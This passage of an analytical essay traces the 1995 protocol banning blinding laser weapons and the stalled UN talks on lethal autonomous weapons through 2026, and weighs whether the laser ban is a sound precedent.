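That spring the Chinese state company Norinco offered a laser weapon for export at arms fairs. The ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" stood on a tripod and weighed about 33 kilograms. According to Norinco's specifications, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and at up to five if the victim was looking through a magnifying sight. It fired at two wavelengths at once, which made protective goggles much less useful. The sales leaflet listed a major use as to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy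 soldiers, whereas other governments had always said their lasers were for other purposes. Doswald-Beck thinks the news helped the campaign, because many ministries had still believed such weapons were far off, if they were coming at all.

In May, Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American programmes, five of them active, and said that most of Congress did not know about them. Two months earlier, an assistant defense secretary had told Leahy and Evans that the department had two such systems. Human Rights Watch had also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Army's 1994 legal review of its rifle-mounted laser, which the Army hoped to get permission to start producing in June.

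Some American officers already had doubts. When Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in early 1995, their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, refused to let them use the devices even to dazzle people. The Pentagon began to review its policy, and the argument went on through the summer. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry to ask for a policy against deliberate blinding.

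Perry announced the new policy on 1 September. It prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban their use. The day before, the Army had awarded the first production contract for a rifle-mounted laser. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded the policy to protect every existing programme, since the Army classed the rifle-mounted laser as a device against optical equipment. The suspicion was reasonable, but the Pentagon cancelled the laser on 5 October. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that civilian leaders had judged it too heavy to carry and of little real value.

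Writers disagree about what mattered most in the American reversal. McCall says the Chinese sales effort contributed to it and was possibly the greatest single spur to a ban. Doswald-Beck gives more weight to the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage that followed, and Congress. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there was no clear military need for it.

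These explanations are compatible, and everything happened within about five months, so the order of events is little help in choosing between them. The authors may also overrate what campaigning achieved, because Doswald-Beck and Peters worked for organisations that had campaigned for the ban, and Arkin had made some of the information requests behind the Human Rights Watch report. The Pentagon's account gives some support to the Chinese explanation. When its spokesman announced the cancellation, he said the United States had an opportunity to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

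But fear of foreign lasers could also have led to the opposite policy. The Marine Corps was worried about enemy lasers too, and it responded by asking for a laser weapon of its own. The ZM-87 seems to have strengthened the case for a ban mainly because few senior officers wanted the American equivalent enough to fight for it.

### Bargaining over four articles

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the committee on lasers, set aside just four half-day sessions because mines were the main business. China had said only that the conference should concentrate on mines, so nobody was sure what it would do. On 26 September its delegate said China was ready to negotiate. The remaining disputes were about how much the protocol would cover.

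Article 1's definition of the banned weapon borrows heavily from Perry's announcement. The American delegation proposed replacing "primarily designed", the wording Britain preferred, with his phrase "specifically designed". The Americans said that "specifically" covered a laser for which blinding was only one function among several, but the French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The ICRC's delegate argued that a prohibition should not depend on an ambiguous word, and asked the conference to write the American meaning into the text. The delegations agreed after consulting their capitals, so the article covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

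These extra words narrowed a gap that the US Army's lawyers had noticed in 1994, when they wrote that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the rifle-mounted laser, because its main effect was on optical devices and its effect on people was "ancillary". That argument is harder to make under the final text, but a government can still say that blinding is a side effect of its laser and not one of the functions it was designed for.

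"Unenhanced vision" also came from Perry's policy. The American delegation said it wanted the phrase to exclude systems for countering optical equipment. Other delegations found the phrase unclear, so the Americans defined it as vision with the naked eye or with "corrective eyesight devices", meaning glasses or contact lenses. A laser designed only to blind people looking through binoculars or gunsights therefore falls outside Article 1. Peters and Arkin regard this as a serious loophole, because binoculars concentrate the beam and the eye takes all the damage.

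Austria proposed the ban on transfers, which is also in Article 1. It warned that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which could then use it. Several delegations were reluctant to open another subject when they were already struggling with the rules on use, but they asked their capitals for instructions. The outcome was still uncertain on 3 October, but two days later the clause was in the text. It forbids parties to transfer the weapon to any state or "non-State entity", so it also covers sales to armed groups. The protocol does not include the proposed ban on production.

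Article 2 caused the most trouble. The January draft would have prohibited using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare, including a rangefinder that a soldier deliberately turned on someone's eyes. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the conference should worry about potential victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The United States also objected that the phrase "method of warfare" was ambiguous. According to Doswald-Beck, this objection had more to do with the difficulties the phrase had caused the United States under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

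Delegates tried several ways round the problem:

- Germany suggested a ban on ordering the use of lasers to blind. Some delegations pointed out that soldiers give orders too, and China complained that the rule would miss a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative.
- Hoffmann proposed a prohibition that states would carry out through training, a phrase that he took from Perry's statement. A few states still disliked the element of intent, and others thought that the ban on blinding was not clear enough.
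- A small group under a Bulgarian diplomat proposed that states should instruct their forces to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function". Sweden thought that this was too vague.

On the evening of 3 October, Sweden asked a few other delegations to meet informally, and they produced the final wording. States must take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid causing permanent blindness when they use laser systems. The word "feasible" apparently came from the Dutch. The duty falls on the state, and no article directly prohibits a soldier from blinding someone with a laser that has another purpose. Most states would have accepted the stronger rule, but the few most concerned presented their compromise as the only one possible. Fifteen states made statements for the record, and many governments stressed that they had wanted something stricter.

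The weakness of this compromise showed within weeks. In November 1995 W. Hays Parks, the Army lawyer who had prepared the 1988 opinion, wrote a preliminary analysis of the protocol. He argued that the conference had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and had not outlawed using a laser to blind an individual enemy soldier. Leahy and Evans protested that this would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the distinction and confirmed that the ban on weapons designed to blind also protected individual soldiers.

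Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers. Nearly everyone had accepted this since January, but at the informal meeting on 3 October the negotiators added that legitimate uses include "laser systems used against optical equipment", apparently to win some delegations' agreement to Article 2. Doswald-Beck reads the addition narrowly. If a beam disables a camera that sends its picture to a screen and happens to hit someone nearby, the injury is incidental. If an operator aims at a man looking through binoculars, the beam blinds the man without damaging the binoculars, so the injury is direct. That is the more natural reading of "incidental", but the article does not state it, and a government that wanted to use a laser this way could argue otherwise.

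Article 4 defines how much loss of sight counts as blindness. Austria cited the World Health Organization's definition of blindness and low vision, which began at visual acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The United States proposed 20/400, a narrower test that would have left out many badly injured people. The ICRC brought in John Marshall, a specialist on laser injuries, who told delegates that neither figure was suitable. Acuity tests measure blur, such as that caused by cataracts, while a laser destroys parts of the retina. He recommended defining blindness in words instead.

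Some delegations insisted on a numerical threshold so that they could tell whether someone had violated the protocol, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The article therefore combines a description with a number. It defines blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision" that is seriously disabling, with acuity below 20/200 "measured using both eyes". Taken literally, this excludes some severe injuries. Human Rights Watch describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a red flash while looking through a rangefinder with his left eye and lost the sight of that eye. A soldier with the same injury and a healthy right eye would not meet the test. The definition also omits loss of the field of vision, which the conference noted as an issue to reconsider later.

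### Adoption and entry into force

The committee approved the text on 6 October, and on 13 October the conference adopted it by consensus among 44 states, by Arkin's count, including the United States. The talks on mines, the reason for the conference, ended in deadlock, and the laser protocol lost a provision as a result. States had agreed that it should apply to civil wars as well as wars between states, and had planned to copy the wording of the revised protocol on mines. Since there was no revised protocol to copy, they left the provision out of the text and recorded their agreement in the committee's report. Mostly for lack of time, they also dropped an Austrian proposal that parties should consult one another about compliance problems.

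The protocol reached the necessary twenty acceptances in January 1998 and entered into force that July. The US Senate had not yet approved it, but Clinton had said that the United States would abide by its terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998). Most of the protocol's 109 parties joined after it was in force. The Dutch government's list of parties, Overheid.nl's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, shows that Algeria accepted it in 2015 and Afghanistan in 2017.

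## Why the talks on autonomous weapons have stalled

The CCW's parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers fourteen months after their first expert discussion of the weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve years and have so far agreed on a working definition, some general principles and a mandate to draft a document that may or may not be binding. The talks have stalled mainly because the United States and Russia do not want new binding rules, and the consensus rule lets either of them block the rest. The parties have also had trouble deciding which weapons the rules should cover, and the majority that favours a treaty is less united than its votes suggest.

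### From expert meetings to a draft

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. They held three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The fifth review conference then handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. From then on the parties adopted a report by consensus after each session, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Any delegation could therefore block wording it disliked.

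In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, among them that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. None of the eleven forbids a weapon, and governments with very different plans could accept them all. The parties still had no agreed definition, which had hampered the talks, according to Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. (Robert Work had been US deputy defense secretary.)

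Many states wanted the sixth review conference, in December 2021, to open negotiations on a protocol. The United States, Russia, India and Israel were among those that would not agree, and the conference instead gave the group ten more days of discussion in 2022. In 2023 the parties agreed, as a compromise, that the group would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It would draft the contents of a possible agreement but leave open whether that agreement would be a treaty. The group was to meet for ten days a year and finish preferably by the end of 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but it took until September 2026.

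Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. Its resolutions do not bind the CCW's parties, but the votes record each government's position. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 161 for the second in 2024. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 votes for the third. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, five voted against and nine abstained.

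Support barely changed over these years, while the requests became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York, outside the CCW. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes the newsletter Spoiler Alert, which favours a treaty. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against the 2026 text, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

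### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, wrote a draft and kept revising it as delegations commented. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready, and 66 of them were CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 members.

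Officially, the group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating the hours after midnight as part of the same day, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets and the time of the attack.

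Before the adoption, the chair read out his understanding of these words, which a United Nations transcript records. He said the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have identified, such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

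The elements contain few prohibitions that go beyond existing law. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, but existing law already does so. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the ICRC concluded afterwards that the group had not agreed on the content of any new prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles.

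Most of the text therefore concerns how states should use the weapons that remain legal. They should operate them under a responsible human chain of command, and humans remain responsible for their use. States should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation and, where feasible, be able to switch the weapons off. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

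An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025, was stricter in several places:

- It prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC says that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final report.
- It told states to restrict the weapons to "military objects". That had gone by July 2026.
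- It told states to ensure that they could deactivate the weapons in time, or that the weapons would disable themselves. The final version asks for this only where feasible.
- It required the components of a system to be "functionally integrated", where the final version has "operating together".

The limit to military objects matters because other objects can stop being lawful targets before a weapon reaches them. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus. An army may lawfully attack the bus while it carries troops, but if the troops get off before the weapon arrives, the weapon hits a civilian vehicle. A tank or a warship remains a military object throughout. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which was not in the December draft either.

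Austria complained to the conference's preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is milder, saying that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

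Even this text came with reservations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Because some states accepted the elements only because they weren't a treaty, the consensus was weak evidence that a treaty was close.

### Which weapons count

A treaty's effect depends on its definition, and paragraph 25 gives awkward results when applied to weapons that armies own or are buying.

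The definition probably covers a warship's missile defence. In automatic mode, its guns detect an incoming missile, select it and fire, because a sailor could not react in time. The guns are meant to hit missiles, not people, but the chair's reading makes their purpose irrelevant, and they could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. Hardly anyone wants to ban these guns. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older defences of this kind cause less concern because the operator is close by and can switch them off, and the targets are simple shapes in the sky. These factors are not in the definition and would matter only under the rules on use, which such guns could easily satisfy.

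Whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on how the operator uses it. If the operator sends it to strike one chosen radar station at a set time, the exception applies. If the operator sets it to circle a valley and attack any radar that switches on, the munition selects the target and the moment, so it counts as autonomous. The case is less clear if an officer sends it against an air-defence battery that scouts saw that morning. The battery is a particular formation that personnel identified, but if the munition waits for a vehicle to come into the open, nobody has fixed the time of the attack.

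The munition may be the same in all three cases. This is a problem for a definition based on capability, because the exception depends on what people decide in a particular attack. The exception can work in a rule about use, but it is hard to apply in a rule against making or selling such weapons, because the manufacturer doesn't know how the buyer will use them.

Many attack drones now have software that takes over if jamming cuts the radio link. Suppose an operator locks a drone onto a truck and the link fails five seconds before impact. The drone finishes the attack alone, but a person chose the truck and the moment, so the exception should apply. If the software loses the truck behind a building and then locks onto another truck, the machine has selected a target. A drone that abandons the attack when it loses the truck may differ by only a few lines of code from one that searches again.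 Under the capability test, the second drone would be an autonomous weapon even if it never had to search. Turkey stated for the record that the text allows autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, which could cover a good deal of searching.

Targeting aids, which go through images and suggest targets for a person to approve or reject, raise a different difficulty. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats software that draws an operator's attention to objects, but cannot act on them, as assistance to a human-operated system. Under paragraph 25, the person's approval also counts as intervention. But there is no minimum for how long the person must look or how much they must know. Someone who approves a suggestion every few seconds is still intervening, so the warning about automation bias, which was written for autonomous weapons, would not apply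 to targeting aids, where the bias may be worst.

The looser wording about components may bring some of these aids back in. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, though the two might well be "operating together". The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. In a network where any sensor may pass data to any weapon, he argues, nobody can say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon, and states might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

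States that already own autonomous weapons will accept a definition this broad only if the rules attached to it are mild. A strict prohibition would need a narrower category, such as weapons that target people or weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and the group could not agree on either.

### What governments want

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly. It wanted a non-binding document because states could revise one as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. But under the paper's timetable the first version would not be ready until the end of 2029, which weakens the argument about speed.

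Russia's representative told the preparatory committee in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions, according to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also said that such weapons have great advantages and may do less harm than others. Russia accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how. It prefers the expert group to remain a place for discussion and considers talks in any other forum counterproductive. According to Jurist, Russia argued in a 2024 paper, which it cited again in November, that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

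China has taken a position between the two camps. In 2018 it proposed a definition that covers only weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China has supported a ban on using such weapons, but few armies would want one, so the ban would constrain China little. In September 2026 its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. China abstained in the October vote.

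India has argued that a binding instrument would be premature and that the subject belongs in the CCW. It voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026. Israel has maintained that existing law is enough and that autonomy can help forces comply with it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel, the United States and Russia as the arms producers whose opposition weakened the November outcome.

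Ukraine's position is the least clear. It has an obvious interest in drones that keep working under jamming, but it did not join Russia and the United States in voting against the October resolution. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, groups it with the European and NATO states, not with the seven countries that led the push for a treaty.

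Those seven are Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued in a joint paper that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Austria had told the preparatory committee that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It wanted a protocol that separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons, and warned that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way.

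The ICRC agrees with the seven on urgency and is more specific about what the rules should contain. It argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people because soldiers may surrender or be wounded, and it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon posed no risk of unlawfully attacking them. It also expects that police forces and armed groups would get hold of the weapons.

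Other governments want rules but are less sure about a treaty. Japan said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without human involvement. But it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted the states with advanced technology to take part. In September 2026, Britain called for a way forward with "broad support" within the CCW but did not commit to a treaty.

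### The Review Conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on new protocols, had circulated a plan for states to draft a protocol by 2028. The seven states wanted a draft within a year, while the American plan would have taken five years and produced nothing binding.

| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
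|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' annual meeting in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru | A new protocol | Draft to the annual meeting in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the review conference in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal status is left open | Report to the annual meeting in 2028 | 10 days a year |

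On the first morning, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention was working. They still discussed autonomous weapons, much of the time in private. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

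*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters of Peru's plan made concessions. The account is partly second-hand, since it relies on what delegates said in the corridors.

- By Thursday evening, states had put brackets, the mark of disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the plan. Some proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
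- On Friday afternoon a new version appeared with the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
- At about two in the morning the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
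- By half past three both were gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before five on Saturday 21 November, though its final document is dated Friday. The United States had argued for a non-binding text, but it is hard to tell how much it would have blocked on its own, since Russia's refusal to agree to the last few words made that unnecessary.

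日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the adopted final document. The expert group is to work out, by consensus, an instrument that specifies how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. It is to do this without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The group will also consider whether the laws need codifying or developing further. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair reports on progress to the parties' annual meeting that November.

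The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward", in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The Swiss view has some merit, because the old mandate was for a list of elements and the new one is for the instrument itself. The absence of the word "negotiate" may also matter less than the struggle over it suggests. The experts' draft on blinding lasers was not binding either, and a binding protocol followed nine months later. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" could do more damage, because a state that opposes a ban can now argue that the group was never asked to write one.

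### How much the consensus rule explains

Under majority voting, the CCW would very probably have opened negotiations in November 2026, so the consensus rule partly explains why it did not. The rule also affects drafts before any final decision, because supporters of a text make concessions in the hope of satisfying the last objector. In September they gave up the ban on unpredictable weapons, and in November they gave up the word "negotiate", but Russia and the United States still did not commit to a treaty.

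But Protocol IV passed under the same rule, after the United States gave up its lone opposition, so the rule cannot explain why the two cases differ. The objectors of 2026 have most likely not moved because they value autonomous weapons more than the United States valued blinding lasers, and because several of them object at once. If the United States reversed its policy again, Russia could still refuse, and Israel and Turkey have their own objections.

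The rule also makes the majority look more solid than it is. The 163 states that voted in October 2026 asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be non-binding. About 98, including undecided states, were prepared to support or consider a binding one. Only about a dozen backed the one-year deadline. A government that is unsure about a treaty can safely vote for one while it expects Russia to block it, so some of these votes might disappear if the veto were removed.

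The parties decide by consensus partly out of habit. Caughley argues that the convention does not clearly require consensus for lesser decisions, and that argument would probably extend to a mandate for an expert group. The parties have kept to consensus anyway, because many of them think a protocol adopted against the wishes of the main military powers would be worth little. Majority voting would have changed less than campaigners hope, because the United States and Russia would have stayed out of any treaty the majority wrote.

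### A treaty made elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of willing governments could hold its own conference, as happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Or the General Assembly could start negotiations and adopt the result by vote. It did something similar with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days.

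Either way, the supporters would control the text. They could set a deadline, restore the ban on unpredictable weapons and add the prohibition on targeting people, which has no prospect in the CCW at present. All 193 UN members could take part in an Assembly process, including the 65 or so that have not joined the CCW. The groundwork already exists, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all spoke at the consultations in New York in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

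A treaty on autonomous weapons would lack the states whose weapons worry its supporters most. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China and India probably would too. No nuclear-armed state took part in the General Assembly's 2017 talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none has joined the treaty since. An autonomous weapons treaty might attract more of the countries able to make the weapons, because many more can build a drone than a nuclear warhead. Brazil, for example, has an arms industry and wants to be bound. But the treaty would mainly constrain governments that already intended to show restraint.

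Governments with hostile neighbours also have reason to hesitate over a ban those neighbours may not join. 日本時事新聞 points out that Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan and leave the weapons around it unregulated. The same worry can lead countries to leave a treaty they have already ratified. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

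A separate treaty could also make agreement inside the CCW harder. After the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, the United States and other large producers sought a weaker CCW protocol on the same weapon. It failed in 2011 because dozens of governments, many of them parties to the 2008 treaty, refused to endorse a lower standard than the treaty's.

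## Whether the laser ban is a sound precedent

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have cited Protocol IV since the first CCW meeting on the subject. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum for the delegates, drew the lesson that preemptive bans can work. The argument depends on four premises:

- States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle.
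- The ban has held.
- Armies have held back because of the ban.
- Autonomous weapons resemble blinding lasers in the ways that matter.

States banned blinding lasers before any army had issued them in large numbers, and nobody has proved a breach since. It is much less clear that the ban caused this restraint, and autonomous weapons lack most of the features that made blinding lasers easy to give up.

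### Prototypes and early use

The ban came too late to prevent development. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch counted at least five American laser weapon prototypes, and cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. The United States had already sent two of the designs to the Gulf War in 1991: two Stingrays, which were mounted on armoured vehicles, and the hand-held Dazer. Arkin reports that the troops used neither, and that commanders had worried about the dangers and the lack of any policy on their use.

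These deployments probably don't amount to fielding. According to Peters, a US Army general said in 1994 that the Army had since taken both Stingrays apart and had fielded no other laser weapon. In July 1995 the Army was still planning how soldiers would use such weapons. The ZM-87 is harder to dismiss because its Chinese manufacturer had a finished product for sale, but the sales leaflet doesn't show that any army had bought it. Human Rights Watch believed that no country had begun full-scale production.

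Several reports suggest that soldiers had used lasers against people's eyes before 1995, though most are weak. *Optical warfare* (Haystead, 1997), a trade magazine article, mentions a claim that the British navy's Laser Dazzle Sight may have brought down three Argentine aircraft in the Falklands War. Michael Heseltine, who became defence secretary soon after the war, said that ships had carried the device but had not used it. Haystead also repeats a belief that Vietnamese forces blinded Chinese soldiers with Soviet carbon dioxide lasers in the 1970s, but concedes that there is no documentary evidence. The story is also technically doubtful, because a carbon dioxide laser's beam does not reach the retina.

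The evidence from the Iran–Iraq war is better. American military medical intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes there. The injuries most likely came from the rangefinders on Iraqi tanks, which crews may have aimed at troops on purpose. A figure of more than 4,000 Iranian casualties also circulates, but *Blinding weapons*, a page on a laser-safety website, traces it to a 1997 CIA document whose origin is hard to establish, and notes that the 1990 intelligence report on the injuries does not contain it.

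If so, Iraqi soldiers blinded people with lasers years before the ban, but with equipment that had another purpose. The campaigners' premise is therefore probably true of lasers designed to blind, which Article 1 covers, but probably false of blinding with lasers in general, which the protocol does not explicitly prohibit.

### The record since 1995

Nobody has established a violation of the laser ban. Even a leading critic of the precedent, Crootof (2015), wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no party had ever violated it and that no state had used such a laser in armed conflict. Saying that no party has violated it is less safe, because the protocol has no inspections and no procedure for investigating complaints. A violation would be hard to establish anyway, because Article 1 depends on what a laser's designers intended, which an eye injury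 does not reveal.

The protocol treats similar acts quite differently:

| What a force does | How Protocol IV treats it |
|---|---|
| Fires a laser designed to blind the naked eye permanently, in war | Breach of Article 1 |
| Supplies such a laser to another state or an armed group | Breach of Article 1 |
| Builds such a laser, stores it or issues it to troops | Lawful |
| Fires a dazzler, designed to impair sight only temporarily | Outside Article 1; Article 2 requires precautions against permanent blindness |
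| Deliberately turns a rangefinder on an enemy's eyes | Outside Article 1; hard to reconcile with Article 2 |
| Fires a laser designed to blind people who are using binoculars | Disputed |
| Aims a laser at a foreign crew in peacetime | Outside the rules on use, though other agreements may apply |

The early signs were good. The Pentagon had cancelled the Army's rifle-mounted laser, and Doswald-Beck wrote in 1996 that Norinco seemed to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale. By 1997 the US Army was testing Stingray again but allowed units to use it only to detect enemy optics, according to Haystead. It had also moved part of the rifle-mounted laser's budget to a successor that finds enemy lenses by their reflections. The successor's beam was dangerous to the eye only within 25 metres, a small fraction of the cancelled weapon's range.

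Human Rights Watch was not reassured, and as the protocol was about to take effect, it wrote to Defense Secretary William Cohen about what it called an "explosion" of dazzler programmes (*HRW Questions US Laser Programs*, 1998). It suspected that the Pentagon was modifying the old blinding lasers, including the rifle-mounted one, and relabelling them as dazzlers. The project's leader had told Haystead a year earlier that there were no plans to let the rifle-mounted laser's successor attack optics, so the suspicion may have been wrong about that device. The letter also cited a July 1996 American intelligence report that concluded Russia led the world in developing blinding lasers.

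Dazzlers have since become ordinary military equipment, and Crootof mentions that American forces used them in Iraq. A state that uses one complies with Article 1 if the designers meant the effect to be temporary, but they may not be able to guarantee that it will be. Myron Wolbarsht, an eye specialist at Duke University, told Haystead that dazzling someone takes nearly as much energy as blinding them permanently. He thought that flash blinding could work only at night, and that trying it in daylight would almost inevitably do permanent damage. Some later dazzlers measure the distance to the target and cut their power at close range, which reduces the danger as long as the sensor works.

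Critics accuse China more often than any other party of ignoring the ban. The Washington Free Beacon reported an "apparent violation" after the official military newspaper, PLA Daily, wrote that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons", which it said were mainly for blinding targets at short range or damaging night-vision equipment. A State Department official expressed concern. But the protocol lets a party make such lasers and issue them to its troops, so the report would not prove a breach even if it were accurate. It does undermine the claim in *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers.

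### Lasers aimed at pilots, crews and border guards

Most of the well-known laser incidents since 1995 took place outside war. In April 1997 an American naval officer and a Canadian pilot reported eye injuries after flying a helicopter past the Russian merchant ship Kapitan Man, off the coast of Washington state. Doctors found damage consistent with a laser, but investigators could not establish the source.

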